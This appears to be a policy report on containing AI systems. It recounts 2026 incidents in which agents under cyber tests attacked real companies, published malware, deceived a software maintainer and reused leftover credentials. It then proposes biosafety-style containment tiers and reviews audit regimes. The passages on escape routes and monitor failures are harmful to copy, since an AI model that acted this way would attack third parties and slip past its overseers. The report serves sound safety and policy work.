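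Anthropic started checking its past tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It stopped all its cyber tests that day, and by the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs. In one, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked that company in four separate runs and reached a database of customer or business records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after recognising that the target was real.

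On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular and began contacting the three victims. Neither of the two it could reach had noticed the attack. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website from its test environment, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August. Meta had a similar incident with its Muse Spark 1.1 model and blamed a configuration error by the testing firm, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) reports that an Irregular spokesperson attributed Meta's incident to the same problem that Anthropic had found.

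Anthropic's first search missed a set of runs that also turned out to have internet access. Staff came across them in August while collecting records for an outside review, and found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other incident of similar or greater severity. As the late discovery illustrates, a developer that is wrong about which tests had a connection may also search the wrong records.

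*Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the contractor Irregular, traces the problem to a single test scenario whose fictional company name matched a real domain. This fits the attacks on the company with that name, but Anthropic says its first three incidents came from three different scenarios, and Irregular's account concentrates on only one of them. The Record pointed out that Irregular also did not say how many incidents there had been in total.

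### Internet access by design at AISI

AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions in one run, and Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five).

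In the most serious case, the agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project. It created false identities to persuade the project's volunteer maintainer to accept the code, and when challenged, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused to accept it. AISI has found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

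The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. AISI noticed them on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour, but an agent could have been active for up to three days before then.

None of the agents broke out of the sandbox into AISI's other systems. An inspector who checked only whether the equipment matched the plan would have found nothing wrong, because the plan allowed the internet connection. AISI had accepted this risk with earlier, less capable models and admits that it did not review the decision quickly enough as models improved. It now requires a specific justification for internet access. It is also adding finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task has a legitimate solution.

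### Causes that a facility standard could address

**Design flaws.** OpenAI gave its agents separate sandboxes but let many of them share a service and its credentials, which gave them a way to communicate. The service also kept material left by earlier agents. On 19 July, agents running a different model used some of this material to regain administrator control. Some of AISI's later agents likewise reused accounts that an earlier agent had created. Both cases resemble a laboratory that was not decontaminated between experiments.

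The design of the tests could also lead agents to break the rules. OpenAI's test contained impossible tasks, and some of AISI's prompts wrongly led agents to believe that there was no solution within the rules. An agent trained to keep trying is then more likely to look for a solution outside them. But this can't be the whole explanation, because some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had the information needed to solve the task properly.

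The error at Irregular, a wrong configuration, was much simpler than the one at OpenAI. Someone could have found it before a test by trying to reach an outside website from inside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. When Anthropic later examined its own sandboxes, it found configuration errors that models had used, although none had led to a compromise of outside systems.

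Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with its contractor, Irregular. Neither company checked the connection well enough, though both could have. Because competing developers used the same contractor, one faulty environment put models from three companies on the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats this as a problem in the testing supply chain. Time pressure may have contributed, since Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to deliver results from thousands of simulations.

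Anthropic paused external cyber tests of its unreleased models and resumed them with new requirements. Contractors must normally run tests without internet access and confirm before each evaluation that there is none. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, and check that the task can be solved. Prompts must tell the model what it may not do. An instruction such as "You should not access the internet" is still clear if somebody has left the connection open, when telling the model "You do not have internet access" would be false.

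Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards. Irregular points out that automatic monitoring is difficult because an agent taking a hacking test is supposed to behave like a hacker. An ordinary security program will flag most of the agent's legitimate actions. A monitor must be able to distinguish targets that are part of the exercise from those that are not.

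Relying on what a model writes about its intentions may also be a mistake. Anthropic found that new monitors that do this would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated claims to be in a simulation misled the monitors too. In the same checks, a different monitor that blocks actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

**Late notification.** Most of the delay in reporting breaches came before the testers knew about them. Anthropic published its first three incidents six days after finding them, and AISI took seven days, but the earliest of Anthropic's three had gone unnoticed since April. AISI contained its incident on 28 July but did not tell OpenAI, which could have helped, that an OpenAI model was involved until 3 August.

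A facility standard would do less to address the models' own behaviour. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training. It later revised this view because the models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. In the later account, Anthropic also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted records belonging to the company the model attacked.

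When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 scenario, that model took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of attempts, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic also reran the case where the research model had stopped by itself, and in most of the reruns the model kept attacking. The original run may have ended well by luck, so a facility should not rely on the system inside it to detect a fault and stop.

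### How far the reports can be trusted

Nearly all the evidence comes from the organisations whose tests went wrong. OpenAI did allow an outside investigation, for which two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days on its premises. They stated that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) explains that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the alert in June and the decision to let the test continue, which are probably the most important events for judging how OpenAI ran the site.

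A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected to these terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash. Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It initially lasts eight weeks, covers records from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings.

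It is also unclear how common these failures are. Anthropic's first review found six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If every run carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one bad run in a series of 10,000 would be

1 − (1 − 1/23,500)^10,000 ≈ 0.35

The runs were not independent, since four of the six came from the same test, but the calculation shows that a failure can be very rare per run and still quite likely over a large testing programme. AISI's rate of one in 12 can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, because AISI's agents all had internet access and Anthropic's figure includes many runs that may have had none.

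Nobody has a total for the number of tests run across the industry, including those without incident. METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Other organisations may have had no incidents, or may not have looked for them. Anthropic discovered its incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search.

An inspector would have had no agreed standard for judging whether any of these sites was compliant. The experts quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) said the question of which standards and controls the industry should adopt was still unanswered. AISI could truthfully describe its open internet connection as common practice. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that tests like the one in July "were conducted in a secure environment", although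 the same report explains over several pages how the agents got out.

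## How containment tiers for AI facilities could be defined

There seems to be no published standard for containing AI systems yet. The closest work is at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked for advice on the security of AI agents. MeriTalk reported that CAISI asked, among other things, which security risks are unique to agents. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a summary of the replies, lists isolation and least privilege among their themes. Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task needs. The telecoms company Ericsson described agents as "new insiders", which fits a containment facility well because the system starts inside it.

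According to ExecutiveGov, CAISI's draft guidance on testing AI models also treats internet access during a test as a particularly consequential choice, but mainly because a model might look up the answers. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), which scores national policies, deals with containment more directly. It awards marks for guidelines on containment research, limits on deploying systems that nobody can adequately contain, and emergency plans with backup containment. A regulator would still have to decide what counts as adequate, and tiers are one way to do that.

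### From pathogen to AI system

The counterpart of a biological agent is the model, meaning its weights. The model's tools fit better under the procedure, because the facility chooses them, much as a laboratory chooses whether to centrifuge a culture. Tools still affect the risk, since weights connected to a web browser are plainly more dangerous than the same weights in storage. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), which sets risk tiers for biological AI, treats protein design as perhaps a moderate risk in isolation, but a higher one if the user is an insider, can have DNA made, or lets the system carry out the work autonomously.

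Measured capability replaces the risk group. A containment facility needs separate measurements of how much harm a system could do outside and how good it is at getting out. For example, a narrow model that designs toxins could be very dangerous in the wrong hands yet have no way to open a network connection.

*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) connects particular abilities to particular escape routes. A system good at planning and hacking might use security flaws, while one good at technology research might find a side channel, such as sending signals by varying its power use. A system good at manipulating people might persuade somebody to let it out. A facility could therefore use measurements of these abilities to decide which barriers to strengthen.

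*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) rates a system's escape potential from 0 to 3. Level 0 is conventional software. A level 1 system may reach its goal in an unexpected and undesirable way, and a level 2 system deliberately tries to hack its environment. A level 3 system has the ability and drive to get through most cybersecurity and containment procedures. The paper also scores autonomy, complexity of goals and resemblance to a human, and the highest of the four scores determines the safeguards. Under this scheme, a system that scores 2 is treated as a weak human adversary. A system that scores 3, or might come to, is kept on a network with no outside connection, under strict rules on contact with it.

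The scale is too coarse for the systems of 2026. Williams and Yampolskiy saw little risk of hostile escape at level 2, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face fit the description of level 2 and still escaped. A regulator would need several levels between trying to hack an environment and defeating most defences. UK AISI has begun the necessary measurements with SandboxEscapeBench, published in March 2026, which tests whether agents can break out of their sandboxes.

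The experiment is the counterpart of the laboratory procedure, and the isolated computing environment is the primary barrier. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, set six requirements for that environment. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is their term for AI with roughly human ability across many tasks.)

- The system has no unintended channels in or out, including radio interference and deleted files left on a disk.
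- It cannot alter the logs or the records that programmers use to examine it.
- Automatic checks, or tripwires, stop it if it leaves its permitted area, and it cannot remove them or study them closely.
- Researchers can repeat any run exactly, so that they can investigate strange behaviour.
- A reset returns the hardware to a clean state after each test.
- Tests that run at the same time, or on the same hardware, cannot communicate.

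Ten years later, OpenAI's July tests failed at least three of these. Agents found a route to the internet, exchanged messages between sandboxes and reused material that earlier agents had left behind. Disconnecting the computers from outside networks would have prevented only the first. Babcock and colleagues likewise warned in 2016 that a disconnected computer can still have corrupted logs or altered hardware.

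UK AISI's sandboxing toolkit separates isolation into three parts: the tools a model can use, the host computer it runs on, and the network it can reach. A facility may isolate one part well and another badly. In AISI's July tests, for example, the agents never broke out into the institute's other systems, but the network was open. An overall score would have hidden that weakness, so a tier should set a separate minimum for each part.

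The secondary barriers are the surrounding network, the building and the staff. If a software flaw lets a system out of its sandbox, the surrounding network should have no connection to outside networks. Staff matter more here than in a virus laboratory because the system may be able to talk to them. Babcock and colleagues (2017) noted that very few people need direct contact with a contained system, so a facility can screen and train them carefully. But the system might try to trick those people in extremely clever ways, and spies would have good reason to target them.

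An AI facility's equivalent of effluent treatment is reviewing everything that leaves: results, logs, images, program code and weights. An image could carry a hidden message or exploit a flaw in the software that displays it. A BSL-4 laboratory can sterilize its wastewater with heat, but no treatment makes an arbitrary file harmless while keeping the information researchers want. The safest approach is to limit the form of the output. Twenty yes-or-no answers contain only 20 bits, which is enough to distinguish about a million messages but far too little for a working program.

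For an AI facility, the equivalent of a BSL-4 laboratory's yearly verification would be repeated attacks on the barriers. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues proposed a mock test in which a security researcher takes the AI system's place and sees what they can do. In 2017, they added varied drills for the people or programs supervising the system. An attack team should do its work before anything dangerous is inside the facility, just as engineers test a laboratory's ventilation before pathogens are brought in.

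### Grading containment by its cost

Babcock and colleagues sorted containment into three grades, mostly by how much it hinders research. *Light* containment takes about as much effort as adopting a new software library, and includes firewalls and ordinary sandboxes. *Medium* containment noticeably slows the work. It might use specialised hardware, real-time outside supervision, or measures to stop a system from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. *Heavy* containment severely limits what anyone can do with the system. For example, it might allow the system only a few yes-or-no answers, shuffled before anyone reads them.

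Each grade builds on the layers of the one below, as biosafety levels do. But a grade based on cost mainly reflects what developers will accept. A regulator needs to know how much containment the hazard requires, which may be very different.

The cost grades help predict where people will cheat. Babcock and colleagues worried that researchers might accept containment up to a point, then disable something essential to get round a limitation. They also thought developers in a race would reject heavy containment because it would make them fall behind. That objection is much weaker for a few licensed facilities under a general prohibition, because they would have no lawful competitors outside the scheme.

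### Tiers attached to a licence

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk tiers as categories based on expected harm that specify in advance which safeguards apply. AI developers already have such categories, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) shows that developers use different tiers for similar risks. xAI, for instance, sets thresholds by scores on public tests of dangerous capabilities. A licensing authority would need the same scale for all developers.

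Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a tiered scale as part of a plan to prevent the development of superintelligence and uncontrolled AGI. The tier depends on a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence. National authorities would grant licences based on independent audits and safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough.

| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before release |
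|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case guaranteeing limited risk, plus features such as a shutdown switch that nobody can remove |
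| RT-4 | Also exceeds a limit on computing power | Prohibited unless an international agreement lifts the limit | Prohibited on the same terms |

The limits for RT-4 are 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ operations a second when the model runs. A cluster working at 10²⁰ operations a second would reach the training limit in about 116 days. An inspector can check these figures, but Aguirre expects better algorithms and cheaper chips to make them less useful over time.

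The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit, placed OpenAI's GPT-3 in Tier 1 under a similar scheme, because it was general but unreliable, and the later o3 in Tier 2. The agents involved in the July attack would probably count as strong in all three properties and fall into RT-3.

Aguirre's tiers classify AI systems, so they can't determine how secure a building must be for a particular experiment. He counts a system as autonomous if someone could easily make it autonomous. This is sensible before a public release, because users will be able to add their own tools. But in a facility that controls which tools a system can use, the rule would put a stored copy and a running agent in the same tier. Adding a containment tier to the security plan that RT-3 requires before training could fill this gap.

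Aguirre also allows exceptions to the general rule. He suggests, for example, that an expert virology system should go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and doesn't act on its own. This is a reason to measure how much harm a system could do separately from its ability to escape.

### An illustrative scheme with four tiers

The following scheme is an illustration, and no regulator has adopted it. Each tier keeps the requirements of the one before it unless a stricter rule replaces them.

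| Tier | Computing environment | Network | Building and staff | What may leave | Tests of the barriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary sandbox | Filtered internet | Normal office security | Any file, with a log kept | At set-up |
| 2 | Virtual machine, wiped after each run | No internet; listed internal services only | Locked rooms; named users | Files that pass an automatic scan | Before each series of experiments |
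| 3 | Separate hardware for each experiment; automatic shutdown | No physical link to outside networks | Background checks; two people approve each change | Fixed formats, approved by someone outside the project | Before each series and after major changes, by skilled attackers |
| 4 | Chips that connect only to listed chips | Shielding against radio signals | Dedicated, guarded site; no personal devices | Short results under a daily size limit; never weights | Continuous, with an outside witness |

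A second table assigns work to a tier according to the system's ability to break out and what the researchers want to do with it.

| Ability to break out | Study a stored model | Run an agent in a simulation | Train a more capable version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weak | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Up to that of skilled human attackers | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Not yet measured | 3 | 4 | No licence until measured |
| Beyond that of the site's attack testers | 4 | No licence | No licence |

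Suppose a licensed facility holds a model that is about as good at hacking as a skilled human. Its researchers propose three experiments.

To study a model's internals offline, researchers load its weights onto a disconnected computer, give it short inputs and record its activations as it processes them. The weights stay frozen, and the model has no tools. Tier 2 is enough to contain this work because even a very capable model can do little with a few seconds of computation and no connection.

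Theft is a greater danger than escape in this experiment, so it could need only Tier 2 containment but RAND's fourth level of security, which is meant to withstand a national intelligence service. A regulator should set the two requirements separately, since a single combined rating would either leave the model's weights poorly guarded or impose expensive escape barriers on a fairly harmless experiment. The classification also holds only while the procedure stays the same. If a researcher lets the model run programs, the experiment moves to Tier 3.

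**Running an agent in a simulated network** belongs in Tier 3, because the agent has tools, works for hours and may receive an instruction to attack. A Tier 3 facility has no physical link to the outside, which protects against the configuration error behind the incidents at Irregular. Its separate hardware removes the kind of shared service that OpenAI's agents exploited.

Williams and Yampolskiy suggest four questions about whether people could intervene in time: how soon a system's output takes effect, how easily operators can see what is happening, how often they look, and whether they can correct it. An agent with a live connection can send a harmful request in a fraction of a second, so a human supervisor would be too late to stop it. Without that connection, the same request reaches only a simulated company, and the supervisor has time to read the log. Tier 3 still needs automatic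 shutdown because the agent might damage the logs or the hardware.

**Training a more capable agent** belongs in Tier 4 because the researchers won't know how dangerous the agent is until they have made it. When OpenAI held back its largest training run in August, it first used smaller runs to assess its models' behaviour and check its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

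A licence could make this approach compulsory. Under the second table, training produces a system that nobody has measured, so the facility must measure it before training it further. If the licence required a new measurement every time the total computing power used in training rose by 25 per cent, the number of stages in a tenfold increase would be

ln 10 ÷ ln 1.25 ≈ 10.3

or 11 stages in practice. Smaller steps would be safer but slower, and a sudden jump in ability could still happen within one step.

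Tier 4 specifies how to do such an experiment, but a government might reasonably decide that nobody should do it at all. Aguirre would be sceptical, since he argues that the pressure to use a system becomes enormous once a developer has spent heavily on it. He also suggests banning systems designed to replicate themselves or escape an enclosure. The two smallpox repositories work under a similar rule, because WHO's advisers review the proposed research as well as its containment.

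### Systems that look for weaknesses

Unlike the Ebola virus, an AI system might look for weaknesses in its containment, and it could do so without any hostile purpose. Babcock and colleagues illustrated this in 2016 with a hypothetical, very capable system trained to get the highest possible score in *Super Mario Brothers*. The system learns to run and jump, then discovers bugs, which it treats as part of the game. Human players have used bugs in Mario games to run their own program code, and the system could do the same to set its score to the largest number the console can store.

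If the program that runs the game can record a larger number than the game can, the system can raise its score further by breaking out of the simulated console. It would then be running code on a real server, where it may discover the internet and many other games of Mario with low scores. By that point, it would have broken through two barriers and received a reward each time.

Biosafety has no good answer to an intelligent opponent, but security engineers routinely design for one. Babcock and colleagues recommended several different layers of defence with alarms between them, so that a system that gets through the first layer sets off an alarm before it gets through the second. An attack with a 1 in 10 chance of beating each of four independent layers has a 1 in 10,000 chance of beating them all.

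That figure is too optimistic. An agent can try repeatedly, and 10,000 independent attempts would give it about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The four layers may also depend on the same software, in which case one flaw could defeat them all and the chance would return to something like 1 in 10. In 2017 Babcock and colleagues found that every major sandboxing product they examined had had a critical flaw discovered within the previous two years. They saw no reason to think any of them would contain an intelligence greater than a human's.

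So the reply works only for systems weaker than the people and programs that test the barriers. Williams and Yampolskiy likewise thought that nobody could confine a level 3 system indefinitely, although people might benefit from limited use of one for a while. This is why the second table includes cases where no licence is granted. Biosafety levels do not need such a category, because a BSL-4 laboratory can in principle hold any known virus.

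### Systems nobody has measured

Under biosafety rules, work on poorly understood agents starts at a high containment level. *Biosafety regulations BMBL and their relevance for AI*, a summary posted on an online forum, says it is unclear how this would apply to AI laboratories. A biologist can wear a better suit or increase the ventilation. Equivalent precautions for AI would still need to let researchers study the system.

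One option, used in the illustrative scheme, is to place unmeasured systems in stricter tiers and allow no further training until somebody has tested them. Even this may not be safe, because testing a system means running it. Babcock and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the tests that would show whether testing is safe "are not necessarily safe themselves". A facility can reduce the problem by studying the stored model first, then running it briefly without tools, and then adding tools one at a time.

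Moving an AI system to a lower tier is harder than moving a virus down, because the system might recognise a test and behave well in order to pass it, which a virus cannot do. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence than a low infection rate in animals. A regulator could require developers to show that they had tried hard to bring out the system's full abilities, for example by training a copy to escape. This would improve the evidence, but the copy would itself need Tier 4 containment. Although the biosafety rule is a good guide to where an unknown system should start, it is therefore a rather poor guide to when the system can move down.

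### Systems that change

A model's hazard can change after further training or when someone gives it a new tool. Biological agents can also mutate, and researchers sometimes alter them on purpose. The standard practice in biosafety is to reassess the risk and, after a major change to a BSL-4 laboratory, to repeat the containment tests.

AI developers have begun to accept similar triggers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models and, in some cases, models used only inside the company. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI will revise a model's safety report if further training changes its capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. At least every six months, OpenAI will also consider whether the reports for its most capable models need updating.

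Retesting works fairly well when someone makes a deliberate, visible change. The main difficulty is that AI software changes much more often than a ventilation system. If a facility updated its software every week and each full test took two days, it would spend more than a quarter of its time testing. Automatic tests could cover routine updates, and the attack team could test changes to the barriers, tools or weights.

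A system can also become dangerous just by running for longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks, which OpenAI gave a limited group inside the company access to. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had not revealed, and OpenAI suspended access until it had built new tests and begun monitoring whole sequences of actions. A licence should therefore specify the longest permitted run, and a proposal to exceed it should count as a major change.

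### Copies and findings

A virus sample can multiply, but someone still has to physically carry material out of the laboratory to steal it. Model weights can be copied without removing the original, so the kind of audit that detects missing vials may find nothing missing after weights are stolen.

The size of the weights offers some protection. Suppose they take up one terabyte, and the facility lets one gigabyte of data leave each day. Even if a thief could use the entire allowance without anyone noticing, copying the weights would take

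1,000 gigabytes ÷ 1 gigabyte a day = 1,000 days

or nearly three years. This protects only against theft over the network, because a person could still carry a disk out of the building, but guards and searches can deal with disks. Aguirre describes hardware controls that would help after a theft as well. Specialised chips could refuse to connect to unlisted chips, or stop working unless an authority regularly renewed their permission. A thief who needed thousands of such chips might be unable to run the stolen model.

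None of these measures protects research findings. A new training method might fit on one page, pass every size limit and help an unlicensed developer build an illegal system. Licensed researchers would also remember what they learned when they changed jobs. Biology has the same problem with dual-use research, and addresses it through expert review before an experiment and again before publication. This review is among the weakest parts of the biosafety system, since most of the countries that Global BioLabs scored have no such oversight. A regulator could copy the process, but should not expect it to work much better for AI.

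### Measuring isolation

A pressure-decay test on a BSL-4 room produces a figure that a second engineer can check, but there is no equivalent figure for AI isolation. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic only half marks for defining its containment measures precisely, because the measures for its current models were mostly broad outcomes and examples. Aguirre wants developers to provide guarantees, as other safety-critical industries do, with a probability and a reason to believe it. Nobody can yet provide either with much confidence for a whole AI facility.

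Some parts of a facility can be measured. A tester inside the sandbox can count how many outside addresses respond, which should be zero. Testers can also measure how much data leaves each day, what share of planted escape attempts the monitor catches, and how long it takes to get from an alarm to a shutdown. For example, an inspector could check OpenAI's 30-minute limit for clearing its most serious alerts by setting one off and timing the response.

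An attack team can also produce something that looks like a filter rating. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a sandbox stops 99.97 per cent of attacks, matching a HEPA filter's rating for particles, the team would need about 10,000 independent attempts without a success, since

0.9997^10,000 ≈ 0.05

Automated attackers could make 10,000 attempts, but the result would apply only to attackers like those in the test. Dust does not get better at passing through filters, so last year's particles are a fair guide to this year's. A new AI model, however, may find a flaw that all 10,000 attempts missed. Inspectors should still collect these measurements because they can reveal a badly run facility, but the measurements cannot establish that a well-run facility will hold a stronger system than those it has faced, and stronger systems pose the greatest hazard.

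### Research that needs a live network

Some experiments seem to need the real internet. An agent may have to download software, which is why AISI gave its agents a connection. Researchers may also want to know how an agent behaves with real people and on unfamiliar websites.

A facility can meet that need without a connection. Staff can copy a large collection of software and web pages, scan it and bring it inside on storage devices that never leave. This costs money, and the copy will soon be out of date. Working offline also makes the test more reliable, since the agent cannot search for published answers, which was CAISI's concern.

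No copy can reproduce how strangers respond to an agent over several weeks. Biologists face a similar limit because they are not allowed to release Ebola virus in a town to see how it spreads. They use animals, computer models and data from natural outbreaks instead, and accept that they will learn less. AI researchers could use paid volunteers in a closed network, or study a weaker system outside containment and assume that the stronger one behaves similarly.

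Tests without live networks may miss some failures. OpenAI discovered its long-running model's failures only when employees used it for real work, after the planned tests had missed them. A rule against live networks would prevent some escapes but delay some of these discoveries. For a system that can attack real computers, the delay is probably worth accepting, because the people whose computers it could reach have not agreed to take part.

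## Who could accredit and inspect AI containment facilities

If a Tier 3 facility reports that it has no link to outside networks, an inspector has to visit and check. The inspector may be careless, badly trained or too friendly with the facility's owner, so somebody else has to check the inspector's work. Many industries already have a system for this, and most of it could be used for AI.

### The chain of trust

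A standard sets out what a site must do, and an assessor checks whether the site meets it. An accreditation body then checks whether the assessor is competent and impartial, and may watch it carry out an assessment.

ISO and IEC, which publish many international standards jointly, have written rules for every link. Garbuglia and colleagues describe most of the rules in the table below. The last column lists ways a regulator might use them for AI.

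| Link | Standard | Subject | Possible use for AI containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | Managing information security | Protecting weights and logs |
| Requirements | ISO/IEC 42001 | Managing AI within an organisation | Assigning responsibility and recording changes |
| Assessor | ISO/IEC 17020:2026 | Inspection bodies | A firm that examines the building and network |
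| Assessor | ISO/IEC 17025:2017 | Testing laboratories | A team that measures what can get out of a sandbox |
| Assessor | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies that certify management systems | A firm that audits the site's routines |
| Assessor | ISO/IEC 17024:2026 | Bodies that certify people | Qualifications for individual inspectors |
| Check on assessors | ISO/IEC 17043:2023 | Providers of proficiency tests | Comparing attack teams on the same task |
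| Accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17011:2017 | Bodies that accredit assessors | Deciding which firms may inspect |

EU law requires each member state to have a single national accreditation body, such as Cofrac in France. This makes it harder for an assessor to shop around for a lenient accreditor. Since January 2026, accreditation bodies have coordinated internationally through Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, which combines the work of two older organisations.

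Proficiency testing is perhaps the most useful of these ideas for AI. In medicine, a test provider might send the same sample to 50 laboratories and compare their results. For AI, the provider could build a sandbox with ten hidden flaws and ask each attack team to find them. A team that found only four would be a poor choice to inspect a Tier 4 site. The provider would also have to change the test often, because teams would soon learn where the flaws were.

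A regulator could use most of this chain now, but an accredited inspection firm can only confirm that a site meets a requirement, and no requirement yet specifies how well a sandbox must contain an AI system.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 covers

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, applies to firms that certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for such firms, and accreditation bodies can use it to assess them (ISO, 2025). *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, calls this "a new certification market" that needs specific competence criteria for certifiers' staff.

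ISO's published table of contents lists rules on conflicts of interest, auditors' knowledge, confidential documents, remote audits and the suspension of certificates. Almost half of the 31 pages deal with how long an audit should take. Audit length matters because a certifier competing for customers can offer a cheaper audit by making it shorter.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, like an ISO 35001 certificate for a laboratory, covers an organisation's management rather than its physical or technical barriers. A testing contractor could hold one and still leave a sandbox connected to the internet, as Irregular did by mistake. An auditor might notice that nobody was responsible for checking the connection, but would not necessarily test the connection itself.

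### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois has gone further than other US states in requiring outside audits, through SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which its governor signed in July 2026. The audit rule applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Latham & Watkins found no similar audit requirement in California's or New York's law (*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

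From 1 January 2028, each of these companies must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the Act and assess its internal controls. A company that qualifies later has 90 days before this requirement applies. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

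The Act requires a company to write a framework for managing catastrophic risk and then follow it. The auditor will therefore check the company largely against promises it wrote itself. If a framework had no precise requirements for isolating a dangerous experiment, an auditor could record full compliance at a badly isolated site.

The auditor can't order anyone to stop work. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, through civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $3 million penalty is 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and most companies that train such models probably take in much more.

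The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier text of the bill, defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a model. This suggests that a contractor running a containment facility only to test other companies' models would not need its own audit. The auditor's review of a developer's internal controls would extend to the developer's contractors, but it would check a contractor's site less directly than a separate audit would. The bill also limits "person" to individuals and nongovernmental organisations, which excludes state-run facilities.

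The same text lets the auditor see unredacted documents and anything else reasonably necessary for the audit. In return, the developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions make sense when a page of notes could contain a valuable training method. But an auditor who can't keep evidence will find it hard to defend an unfavourable report if the developer disputes it.

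The rules on incidents are narrower than the select agent rules, which require a laboratory to report any release. In the earlier text, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so July's break-in at Hugging Face would not have qualified on that ground. It might have qualified under a separate provision on models that use deception to defeat their developer's controls, but that provision excludes evaluations designed to bring out such behaviour and requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Reports are due within 72 hours, and lawyers could argue for longer than that about whether the break-in qualified.

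### California's auditors

California approved two laws in September 2026 that regulate the assessors. AB 1405 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, unregistered auditors may not carry out or sell the audits the law covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register or refer it for enforcement.

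Registration under AB 1405 is less demanding than accreditation. Auditors must provide information, pay a fee and follow rules on independence, but an accreditation body would also examine whether they can do the work.

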